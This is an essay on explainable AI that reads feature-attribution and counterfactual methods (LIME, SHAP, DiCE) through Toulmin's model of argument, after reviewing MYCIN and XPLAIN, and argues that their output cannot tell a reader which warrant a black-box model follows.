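# Feature attributions and counterfactuals as arguments: the missing warrant in explanations of black-box models

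## Claims, data and warrants, from Toulmin to expert systems (1958–1999)

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to the people who rely on them. Most of these models come from machine learning, in which engineers run a procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of past cases, the training data, instead of writing the rules themselves. The finished model takes in features, which are recorded properties of a case such as a patient's age or pain score, and returns a prediction, which is a statement or probability about something not yet known.

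*What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a doctoral thesis on explanation in dialogue, uses decision support for spinal surgery as a case study. Suppose a patient reports back pain of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a model predicts that he will be satisfied with surgery. His surgeon may well want to know why. She can work through the calculation if the model is a short weighted sum, but nobody can usefully follow it if the model is a large neural network. Computer scientists call such a network a black box, and they use the same term for a model whose owner keeps its workings hidden.

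The Swedish public employment service introduced a tool of this kind in 2020. According to Berman, a neural network estimates the probability that a jobseeker will find work within six months, and the caseworker sees a list of ten factors that influenced the assessment, but not how each one affected it. Officials called the system a "black box" in interviews, and one caseworker said they sometimes did not understand what had decided the assessment.

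A local explanation concerns the prediction for one case, and a global explanation concerns how the model behaves across all cases. Either kind is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reaches its predictions, and merely plausible if it only sounds right to the reader. LIME, SHAP and DiCE, three widely used methods, produce local explanations, either as a score for each feature or as a changed version of the case that would have received a different prediction. Whether such output gives the surgeon a reason to believe the prediction is a question about arguments, and philosophers had a vocabulary for it more than half a century before these methods existed.

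### Toulmin's model

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin set aside the logician's premises and conclusions, and described an argument through the questions that a doubter could put to the person making it. Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, reconstructs the sequence. It begins with an assertion, whose content is the claim: this patient will be satisfied with the operation. The doubter asks what the speaker has to go on, and the answer is a datum: his back pain is 4 out of 10. The doubter can accept that number and still ask how anyone gets from there to satisfaction. More facts about the patient will not help at this point, since the same question would come up about each of them. The speaker needs a rule, for instance that patients with mild back pain before surgery are satisfied afterwards. Toulmin called the rule a warrant. (This one is an invention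 for the sake of illustration, and nothing below depends on whether it holds of real patients.)

Few rules about patients hold without exception, so a careful speaker adds a qualifier such as "generally" or "probably" to the warrant and the claim. She may also name conditions under which the step fails, which Toulmin calls rebuttals, such as an infection after the operation. If the doubter asks why anyone should believe the rule, the speaker has to offer backing, such as the follow-up records of several thousand earlier patients. Backing varies a good deal from field to field. In Toulmin's own example, Harry's birth in Bermuda supports the claim that he is a British subject, and the backing is legislation, the British Nationality Acts.

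A warrant applies to patients of a certain kind, not only to the one patient the datum describes. Toulmin's own wording can obscure this, because he wrote that a warrant can take the form "If D, then C", with D for the data and C for the claim. Taken literally, that gives "if this patient's back pain is 4, then this patient will be satisfied", which only repeats the step the doubter questioned. Hitchcock rejects the literal reading. He points out that every warrant in Toulmin's later textbook covers more than the argument at hand, and that the proper form runs from data of this kind to a claim of that kind.

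Toulmin never argued that warrants must be general. Hitchcock, building on Toulmin's hints, reasons that a speaker must be able to defend the warrant independently of the case in dispute, and can do so only if the warrant does not mention that case. This seems right. A surgeon can check a rule about patients with mild back pain against published research and the patients she has treated, but she has nothing against which to check a conditional about one man whose outcome nobody knows yet.

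Van Eemeren, Grootendorst and Kruiger claimed in 1984 that data and warrants are impossible to tell apart in practice. Hitchcock answered with a sample of 50 arguments drawn at random from the English-language monographs in a university library. For 49 of them, he had no difficulty finding a general rule that would license the step from grounds to conclusion and separating it from the stated grounds. The exception came from an early eighteenth-century dialogue about superstition and holy water. Hitchcock did the sorting himself, so the figure reflects one trained reader's judgement, but it puts the burden of proof on those who call the distinction unworkable.

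### What speakers leave out

People seldom state their warrants. Berman (2024), in *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration*, gives the example of someone who suggests closing the window because it is cold inside. Listeners supply the missing rule that closing a window tends to warm a room when it is colder outside. An argument with a part left unsaid is an enthymeme, and the unsaid part is usually the warrant. Enthymemes are common in expert talk too. Berman studied medical conversations and laypeople's explanations of personality assessments, and found that speakers often supported a judgement with a fact without stating the warrant. The linguists Oswald Ducrot and, more recently, Ellen Breitholtz call this unstated rule a topos (plural topoi), a piece of common-sense reasoning that speaker and listener can both draw on. For present purposes, a topos and a warrant are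 nearly the same thing.

Logicians have traditionally treated the unstated part of an argument as a hidden premise that would make the argument formally valid if added. Hitchcock thinks there is no such premise to find. The weakest premise that would make this argument valid is that the patient does not both have a back pain of 4 and end up dissatisfied. Anyone who hears the argument takes the speaker to be relying on more than that, namely a rule that would apply to other patients as well.

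The argument also does not settle which rule it relies on. Hitchcock considers the familiar argument that marijuana should be legalised because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The rule behind it could cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than some legal thing, or marijuana alone. He argues that when we cannot ask the speaker, we should ask whether any of the candidate warrants is well established, and that it is a mistake to look for the single one the argument "really" assumes.

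The surgical argument allows the same choice of rules. "His back pain is 4" could support the claim through a rule about pain of 4 or less, a rule about patients in less pain than most, or a rule about mild symptoms before any operation. When a colleague offers the argument, Hitchcock's advice is sound, and the surgeon may accept the inference if one of these rules is well supported. The advice does not apply so easily to a model, because a model computes its output in a definite way and a medically sound rule may play no part in that computation. The surgeon would then have a justified argument for the prediction but a false belief about how the model produced it. Berman makes the related point that human listeners fill such gaps easily but cannot assume that an AI system reaches its outputs as a person would. This possible difference is much of the reason for wanting an explanation.

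### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

Computer scientists encountered these distinctions well before machine learning dominated their field. In the 1970s many of them were building expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules written by people. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics, is probably the most famous. When MYCIN requested information, a physician could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was working on.

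Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System", reproduces part of a consultation in which the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. When the physician types WHY, the program shows a rule that connects the answer to suppression of the immune system. A second WHY brings up a rule that connects immunosuppression to treatment with corticosteroids, and a third brings up Rule 543. Under that rule, if a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids and the evidence is only circumstantial, there is evidence that the organism is *E. coli* (weight 0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

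In Toulmin's terms, the steroid treatment is a datum, the identity of the organism is the claim and Rule 543 is a warrant. The numbers act as a qualifier, although Clancey notes that they mix likelihood with a judgement of how much it matters to consider the diagnosis when choosing a treatment. The warrant is faithful because MYCIN printed the same rule it executed.

MYCIN lacked backing for its rules. Clancey ran into this problem while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from those rules. His best-known example is the tetracycline rule: if the patient is less than 8 years old, do not prescribe tetracycline. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he had already written an essay about the rule in April 1975, a few months after joining the project, because he understood every word of it but not why it was correct. The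 rule is correct because the drug settles in growing bone by a chemical process called chelation and permanently blackens the teeth, which people do not want. MYCIN contained neither the chemistry nor the preference, and it could give sound advice about tetracycline without them. Wallis and Shortliffe gave a similar example. MYCIN's rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside did not mention that the two drugs strengthen each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

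The missing backing was hard to write into the program, and Clancey's article explains why. Some rules follow from a definition or from the identifying properties of a class of bacteria, and others from plain facts about the world, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. For these, Clancey thought it enough to state the definition or the fact. Causal rules were harder because each step in a causal explanation has finer steps beneath it, and an explanation of the tetracycline rule soon arrives at the theory of chemical bonding. Most people stop asking once they reach discoloured teeth, because they already know that kind of reason for not giving a drug. On this view, an explanation satisfies listeners when it connects with a pattern they have met before.

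Satisfaction is therefore an unreliable sign of truth. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had since discredited the story, but it remained a good way to remember the rule. He also found that physicians very often could not justify rules they followed daily, or did so with such slowness and hesitation that they were plainly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. So even when a human expert has an explicit and reliable warrant, the backing he offers may be something he put together only when asked.

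MYCIN also could not explain the order in which it worked, such as why it considered one hypothesis before another, or established that an infection was meningitis before establishing that it was bacterial. Clancey called this the strategic side of an explanation. Some of the order reflected choices by the people who wrote the rules, who had not recorded their reasons, and some reflected only the sequence in which the rules had been typed in.

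Ten years later, Clancey had become more sceptical about what a justification could be. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but now thought it would have been more honest to call it the team's representation of what three named doctors knew. He had also come to see a justification as a design rationale rather than an objective record of why a rule is true. A design rationale records what was wrong with the previous version of the model, given how people had been using it. He accepted that any number of rationalisations for or against a rule are possible as circumstances change. This weakens the hope for a final, complete backing, but the warrants themselves are still in the program and open to inspection.

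### XPLAIN

William Swartout started with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that helped physicians set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask him questions aloud. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports that some asked how the program calculated a figure, some were unsure what one of its questions meant, and some asked why its advice was reasonable, for example why it proposed temporarily reducing the dose.

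The old Advisor could answer questions about its method by translating its code into English. It would report that if the patient's serum calcium was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. It could not explain that high calcium makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms, because the programmer had not put that knowledge in the code. Swartout compares this to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

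One solution was to store prepared sentences next to each piece of code. Swartout recognized that a programmer might change the code and forget to update the sentence, or the reverse, so that the explanation no longer describes what the program does. Researchers would now call such an explanation unfaithful. His alternative was to have a computer write the advisory program and record the reasons for what it wrote as it went.

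XPLAIN worked from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model held causal facts: raised digitalis, high serum calcium and low serum potassium each increase the heart's "automaticity" (the tendency of parts other than the natural pacemaker to set the beat), which can lead to ventricular fibrillation. The domain principles held general methods, including one for anticipating a drug's toxicity by looking for any finding that, combined with more of the drug, produces a dangerous change, and giving less of the drug if the patient has that finding. An automatic programmer, which Swartout called the Writer, started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it compared the pattern in the principle with the causal facts and found two matches, high calcium and low potassium. For each match it wrote a step that checks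 for the finding and reduces or maintains the dose accordingly. It kept breaking down goals until it reached operations that needed no explaining, such as addition and multiplication, and it saved the whole tree of goals with the matches that had produced each branch.

The explanations came from that tree. A physician who typed "why?" when the program requested the potassium level learned that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may result in ventricular fibrillation, and that the program therefore lowers the dose when potassium is low. Typing "why?" again at the calcium question produced a shorter answer that pointed to the analogy with potassium.

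In Toulmin's terms, "reduce the dose when calcium is high" is the warrant, and XPLAIN could now supply its backing, which consisted of a causal fact about the heart and a more general rule about drugs. The backing was faithful because the Writer had actually used it to produce the step. A developer still had to enter the causal facts and principles by hand. The developer also had to supply any numerical weights the program needed, so the reason for reducing a dose by a quarter rather than a third presumably went unrecorded. But Swartout had shown that a program could give the reasons behind its rules if someone recorded them while the program was being written.

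### Which explanations persuaded auditors

By the mid-1990s there was still little evidence on whether users cared for justifications. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, studied the question in a laboratory, where twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system that performed diagnostic auditing tasks. The system provided trace, justification and strategy explanations, three types based on a theoretical model of argument. A trace, in the usual sense, recounts the steps that led to a conclusion, much as MYCIN's WHY command did. A justification gives the reasons why those steps are acceptable, which is the part that Clancey found missing and Swartout tried to restore. A strategy explanation describes the overall plan. On Toulmin's scheme, the trace supplies data and the rules applied to them,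 and the justification supplies backing. Strategy has no obvious place in the scheme, since it concerns the order of the work more than the support for any one claim.

Ye and Johnson found that explanations could make the system's advice more acceptable to auditors, and that justification was the most effective type of explanation for changing their attitudes. They expected the same result in other fields where decisions are matters of judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify when they are made. Back surgery fits that description fairly well, since the surgeon learns whether the patient is satisfied only after operating. However, the study involved only twenty auditors and one simulated system, and it measured changes in their belief in the system's conclusions. The results are evidence about what persuades professionals, but they do not show whether the auditors were right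 to be persuaded. A well-written justification for a bad conclusion might have persuaded them just as much.

### From written rules to trained models

In all of this work, researchers could argue about how much backing a rule needed, or for whom, because the rule was already written down. MYCIN's rules existed as text before anyone asked for an explanation, and so did the principles from which XPLAIN generated its program.

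A model trained on past cases offers no such starting point. Nobody wrote a rule about back pain into a neural network that predicts satisfaction with surgery. Training adjusted a large set of numbers until the outputs fitted the training data, and a back pain of 4 may raise the prediction for one patient and lower it for another, depending on his age or how long he has been in pain. Some simpler models are easier to put into words. For a black box, though, Swartout's remedy of recording the reasons during construction helps little, because even a complete log of the training need not contain any statement of why mild pain should favour a good result. The surgeon who asked MYCIN why would at least have received a rule, and could then have looked up its support in a textbook. With the neural network, she first has to find out whether any such rule exists.

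## What LIME, SHAP and DiCE compute (2016–2020)

Although the surgeon cannot find a rule by inspecting the neural network, she can run it as often as she likes, entering the same patient with a back pain of 6 or of 3 to see how the prediction changes. LIME, SHAP and DiCE automate such experiments. They differ in which altered patients they create and how they summarise the results, so they can give three quite different explanations of the same prediction.

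### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is "model-agnostic" because it uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The doctor can then use their prior knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction.

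The method relies on the fact that even a very complicated function may look roughly like a straight line close to a single point. LIME trains a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the black box, and requires the imitation to be good only near the case in question. The explanation of case x is the surrogate that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the black box, G is a family of simple models, L measures how badly the surrogate g imitates f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the case, and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models with a limit on the number of features.

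They worked mainly with text and images, and described each case to the surrogate by yes/no features: whether a word occurs, or whether a patch of the picture is visible. LIME makes altered copies of the case by removing a random selection of words or patches, and runs the black box on every copy. It then gives each copy z a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls off. A procedure called the lasso, which drives weak coefficients to zero, selects the K most useful features. Finally, LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error

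Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

with z′ as the yes/no description of the copy. With 5,000 copies, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

The results can be very useful to someone checking a model. One classifier in the LIME paper sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A person checking the model can see, without a theory of the classifier, that this word from the message header has nothing to do with religion.

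A back pain score isn't present or absent, so the LIME software offers two other treatments for tables of numbers. In the raw-feature mode, it varies back pain as a number, and the coefficient is a local slope. The software rescales features before fitting, so the printed slope is per standard deviation, and the user has to convert it to a slope per point on the pain scale. If the converted slope is −0.03, the surgeon may conclude that, in a linear model that imitates the network around this patient, each extra point of back pain lowers the predicted probability of satisfaction by 0.03.

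In its usual setting for tables, the software instead cuts each numerical feature at the quartiles of the training data, which divide the patients into four groups of about equal size. Suppose the quartiles for back pain are 3, 5 and 7. A patient with a back pain of 4 then belongs to the group above 3 and up to 5, and the surrogate's only input for back pain is whether an altered patient stays in that group. A coefficient of 0.08 means that, in a linear model that imitates the network around this patient, a back pain above 3 and up to 5 adds 0.08 to the predicted probability, compared with a back pain outside that range. Patients outside the range may have less pain or more, so a negative slope and a positive range coefficient can describe the same patient and the same network without contradiction. A surgeon who sees only "back pain: 0.08" has to know which setting produced the number to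 interpret it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. The yes/no features may be too simple to express what the model does. For example, no list of visible patches can explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". If the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear surrogate will be faithful. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the black box on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

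### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each feature. The methods gave different numbers. To decide which were right, Lundberg and Lee used the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. They named their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

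Imagine learning a patient's features one at a time. Before the first one, the best guess at the model's output is its average over some background population, typically a sample of the training data. Each new feature moves the expected output up or down, and the feature gets credit for that movement. The credit may depend on what is already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. For M features in a set F, the contribution of feature i is

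φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F without i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and the factorial fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before i.

A model with two yes/no features is small enough to work through by hand. Let a stand for mild back pain and b for pain that began less than a year ago. The features are independent, each is true of half the patients, and the model's score is

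score = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.1b + 0.2ab

The last term is an interaction, because the effect of mild pain depends on whether the pain is recent. A patient with both features scores 0.80, while the average over all patients is 0.45. The expected score is 0.65 if we know only that the patient's pain is mild, and 0.55 if we know only that it is recent.

| Order of learning | Credit to a (mild pain) | Credit to b (recent pain) |
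|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15 |
| b, then a | 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 | 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.125 |

The two contributions add up to 0.35, the patient's score minus the average. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The interaction accounts for 0.075 of each contribution, but a reader can't tell this from the two numbers alone.

LIME does not always have this property. If it gave equal weight to all four combinations of a and b, its best linear surrogate would be 0.15 + 0.4a + 0.2b, which predicts 0.75 for this patient instead of the model's 0.80. A narrower neighbourhood would move the coefficients closer to 0.5 and 0.3. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's weights were chosen by rules of thumb, and they derived weights under which the same kind of regression returns Shapley values. This gave them a practical algorithm,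 Kernel SHAP, which matters because the number of feature sets doubles with every feature added to the model.

They also proved a uniqueness theorem. Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values meet three requirements. The first is local accuracy, and the second is that a missing feature receives no credit. The third is that a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes in a way that increases the feature's effect or leaves it the same, whatever the other features are. The theorem is a good reason to divide the 0.35 this way. But v(S) has to be defined first, and someone has to decide what the model's output should be when part of the input is missing.

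Most models cannot run with missing values, so SHAP fills them in from the background population and averages the outputs. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over patients who share the known features, but to simplify the calculation they allow features to be treated as independent. The software may then combine our patient's back pain of 4 with the disability score of someone who can barely walk, even if no patient has both.

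The choice of population also affects the result. Suppose three quarters of the background patients have mild pain instead of half. The average score rises to 0.55, and the contributions become 0.1125 for mild pain and 0.1375 for recent pain. Recent pain is now the more important feature, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. Mild pain contributes less because more of the background patients share it.

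For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP formula reduces to w(x − average), the feature's weight times the patient's difference from the average. If the weight is −0.03 per point of pain, the patient's back pain is 4 and the average is 6, the contribution is +0.06. This contribution is positive even though a LIME slope for the same model would be negative, because SHAP compares this patient with the average one, while the slope describes the effect of one more point of pain. SHAP supports a statement such as "Averaged over all orders of learning his features, the fact that this patient's back pain is 4 raises the model's expected output by 0.06 relative to this background population."

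### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, approached the subject from a legal perspective. They wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and doubted that a layperson could do much with an account of a network's internal logic. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a loan applicant who earned £30,000 was turned down, and would have received the loan on an income of £45,000.

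Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea of counterfactual explanation from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. They use a looser relation, in which a fact explains someone's belief if she would not hold the belief without it. They stress that this describes the believer, not the world. A man might trust someone because she is a Capricorn, and her birthday would then explain his trust without justifying it. In the same way, a counterfactual can be true of a model that has learned nonsense.

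They also recast one of MYCIN's rules, that a gram-negative, spherical organism is probably *Neisseria*, as a statement about when the program would not be confident of that diagnosis. They conceded in a footnote that the two are not logically equivalent, since some organisms with a different stain or shape might still be diagnosed as *Neisseria*. The difference matters because the rule covered every gram-negative, spherical organism, while a counterfactual applies to only one sample.

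To find a counterfactual x′ for a case x, the software holds the model fixed and searches for an altered case that solves

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d the distance between the two cases. The number λ sets how strongly the search insists on the desired output, and the software raises it step by step until the output is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the changes in all features, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much its values usually vary. A large change in a feature that varies a lot then counts for no more than a small change in one that hardly varies. This distance also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

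Their experiment with law students shows how much the counterfactuals depend on the choice of distance. They trained a small network to predict first-year grades from race, an entrance exam score and the earlier grade-point average, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Once they forced race to be 0 or 1, it proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. The distance they recommended gave more sensible answers. It left the grade-point average unchanged and changed the exam score, and for both black students in the table it also changed their race to white. This was evidence, available without interpreting any of the network's 941 weights, that its predictions for those students depended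 on race.

For the patient whom the model expects to be satisfied, the output might support this sentence: "If his back pain had been 7 instead of 4, and everything else had stayed the same, the model would have predicted that he would not be satisfied."

One such sentence may be of little use, particularly if it changes something the person cannot change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore designed DiCE to find several counterfactuals at once. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

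(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The yloss term encourages validity, meaning that each altered case receives the other prediction. Wachter and colleagues had penalised any distance from the target score, which can push the search towards needlessly large changes if the target is 0 or 1. DiCE's penalty disappears once the output is safely past the threshold, at a probability of about 0.73 when the desired answer is yes.

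The term with dist keeps the altered cases close to the original. The last term rewards diversity through the determinant of a matrix K, whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + their distance). For two identical counterfactuals, every entry is 1 and the determinant is 0. As they move apart, the entries between them shrink and the determinant approaches 1. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying different values. The original method searches by gradient descent, which requires information about how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Unlike LIME, it therefore does not treat the model as a complete black box.

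A counterfactual can be valid and close but still impossible. DiCE lets the user restrict a feature to a range or name the features that may change, so a surgeon could lock the patient's age. After the search, it also undoes small changes to numerical features, as long as the prediction stays flipped. Removing counterfactuals that violate known causal relations requires a separate filter. On census income data, over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age.

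In an example from the same data, DiCE found several ways for a 22-year-old single woman with a high-school education to reach a predicted income above $50,000. One was to finish professional school, work 57 hours a week instead of 45 and get married. Mothilal and colleagues attributed the marriage to a correlation in the data, where married people earn more. The counterfactual describes the model correctly, but it is not sound advice on how to earn more.

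Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are always true of the model because they give its actual outputs, whereas LIME and SHAP approximate it. This is right, but only for each altered case taken individually. They also estimated how well someone could use a few counterfactuals to guess the model's behaviour on cases close to the original. Instead of human readers, they used a simple program that gives each new case the same prediction as the most similar example it has. With four counterfactuals from the census data, the program scored 0.44 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, against 0.19 for LIME's linear model. This is clearly better than LIME but still far from a good grasp of the model, and they left testing with people for later.

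For our patient, DiCE might support the statement, "The model would predict dissatisfaction if his back pain were 7 instead of 4, and also if his back pain were 6 and his disability score 50 instead of 36, with nothing else different in either case." *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of the field, still describes DiCE as well suited to sensitive areas such as finance and healthcare.

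### Necessity and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma, 2020) tests whether feature attributions and counterfactuals single out the same features. The paper defines a feature's value as necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the prediction, and as sufficient to the extent that the prediction stays the same however the other features change. On this analysis, counterfactual methods search for necessary values, while LIME and SHAP are closer to finding sufficient ones.

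The two-feature model shows this difference. Suppose the hospital predicts "satisfied" when the score is 0.6 or above. Our patient's score is 0.8, and it would fall to 0.3 without mild pain and to 0.5 without recent pain. Each feature is therefore necessary for the prediction, and neither is sufficient alone. If the hospital lowers the cutoff to 0.4, mild pain becomes both necessary and sufficient, and recent pain becomes neither. The SHAP contributions are 0.225 for mild pain and 0.125 for recent pain with either cutoff, because they are calculated from the score, which doesn't depend on the cutoff.

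Mothilal and Tan measured necessity on real data by letting DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues change only one highly ranked feature, then counting how often the methods found distinct, valid counterfactuals. They measured sufficiency by holding that feature fixed and letting all the others vary. They used 200 test cases from each of three standard datasets on income and credit.

The top-ranked features usually scored low on both necessity and sufficiency. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the three that LIME or SHAP ranked highest reached a necessity of 50%, and many stayed below 30%. Changing the other 17 features instead produced a counterfactual almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero there and in the income data. The main exception on necessity was LendingClub, a set of loan records in which the lender's own grade for each loan dominates the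 predictions. LIME ranked this grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing it was nearly always enough to obtain one counterfactual, but its sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE as the search method.

These figures need careful interpretation because seventeen features together offer more ways to flip a prediction than any single one, and because the sufficiency test is stricter than the definition of sufficiency. Sufficiency is defined as the share of situations in which the prediction stays the same, but the test uses an optimiser to search for situations in which it changes, and a good optimiser may find one even if they are rare. A score near zero therefore shows that the other features can overturn the prediction, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would.

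Mothilal and Tan turned counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changed. On the two datasets with eight features, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when averaged over many cases, but their rankings for individual cases often differed significantly. In the German credit data, the correlation between the DiCE scores and those of LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25 and sometimes negative. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two in 98% of the test cases.

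The case closest to the surgeon's is a neural network that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Here even LIME and SHAP were almost uncorrelated. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced nearly twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second, because LIME ranked the triage nurse's severity rating third for about a quarter of the patients, and that rating strongly influenced the prediction. A doctor who assumed that LIME's top-ranked feature decided the admission would often have been wrong.

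### From output to sentences

A surgeon is unlikely to read "averaged over all orders of learning his features" in a clinic, so somebody has to put the output into ordinary language. Berman shows how this works for an attribution. A neural network predicts from Sam's taste in music that he is introverted, and LIME picks out danceability as the most important feature. A program can look up that feature's value and state that Sam's preference for danceable music is 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the same way, a high attribution score for back pain becomes "his back pain is 4". In Toulmin's terms, each statement is a datum. It omits the number that LIME or SHAP computed, which was used only to select which fact to mention.

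Counterfactuals are easier to put into sentences. Wachter and colleagues' software already printed them that way, for instance that a woman would have a diabetes risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. If the model predicts that a different surgical patient, also with a back pain of 4, will be dissatisfied, the output becomes "he would be predicted satisfied if his pain were 3 instead of 4". This contains the same datum, a pain of 4, and one altered value that would have changed the prediction.

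Some systems leave out even the datum. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that answers typed questions about a model's predictions. In its evaluation, 73% of the healthcare workers agreed that they would use the program over existing systems to understand a disease prediction model, and 85% of the machine learning professionals found it easier to use. These figures record opinions of the tool and do not show how well anyone understood the model.

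Berman points out that TalkToModel explains a prediction by listing the features that LIME or SHAP ranks highest. For Sam, it would list energy and danceability as the two most important features, without saying whether Sam likes or avoids energetic music. For the surgical patient, it would list back pain first and disability second. The surgeon would have to look up the patient's values for these features to get what Toulmin calls a datum. "His back pain is 4" would give her such a fact, but she would still have to guess the warrant.

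## Why their output does not determine a warrant (2019–2026)

The surgeon's guess could do harm because, as Berman argued in 2024, several rules could lie behind "his back pain is 4", and the methods offer no way to choose among them. In the example of Sam's taste in music, the network may link introversion to a danceability score of exactly 0.34, to any score below some threshold, or to danceability combined with loudness and other features in a way that nobody could put into words. Berman concluded that for black-box models "no warrant can be generated", even with the help of LIME or SHAP.

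In his 2026 thesis, Berman argues that nobody can faithfully link the data from LIME, SHAP and DiCE to warrants. A reader can always attach a sensible rule to "his back pain is 4", but the output gives no grounds for saying that the model follows that rule.

The thesis illustrates the problem with an imaginary bank that adds up the digits of each applicant's annual income in euros and grants the loan if the sum is even. Sam earns €31,000, and the digits add up to 4, so Sam gets the loan. The bank tells every applicant that it decided "on the basis of your income", which is always true. An applicant with a high income who gets the loan will probably conclude that the income was high enough, and one with a low income who is refused will probably conclude that it was too low. Both are wrong, because the bank never considers whether an income is high or low. Berman calls this an illusion of explanatory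 grounding, because the bank and the applicant seem to have established what the decision rests on but have not.

Counterfactuals would not necessarily reveal the bank's rule. An applicant who earns €30,000 is turned down because the digits add up to 3, an odd number. A search for the smallest change could return €30,001, whose digits add up to 4, and the applicant would naturally take that figure for the minimum income. But €29,999 would also have succeeded, with a digit sum of 38, and €30,002 would have failed. SHAP would not reveal the rule either. If half the applicants have even digit sums and income is the only feature, SHAP gives income a contribution of +0.5 for every successful applicant, whatever their income.

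### Opposite rules with the same explanation

No real bank works like this, but different rules that are much more ordinary can also produce identical explanations. The following calculation uses invented models, and its figures follow from them by arithmetic.

Suppose that back pain takes each whole number from 0 to 10 equally often, and that the model uses no other feature. In the falling model, the score is 1 − pain/10. In the step model, the score is 0.325 for a back pain of 0 to 3, and 0.6 for 4 and above. The falling model gives higher scores to patients with less pain, while the step model gives higher scores to patients with more. Yet both models have an average score of 0.5, and both give our patient 0.6. Because back pain is the only feature, SHAP has to assign it the whole difference between his score and the average, which is +0.1 in both cases.

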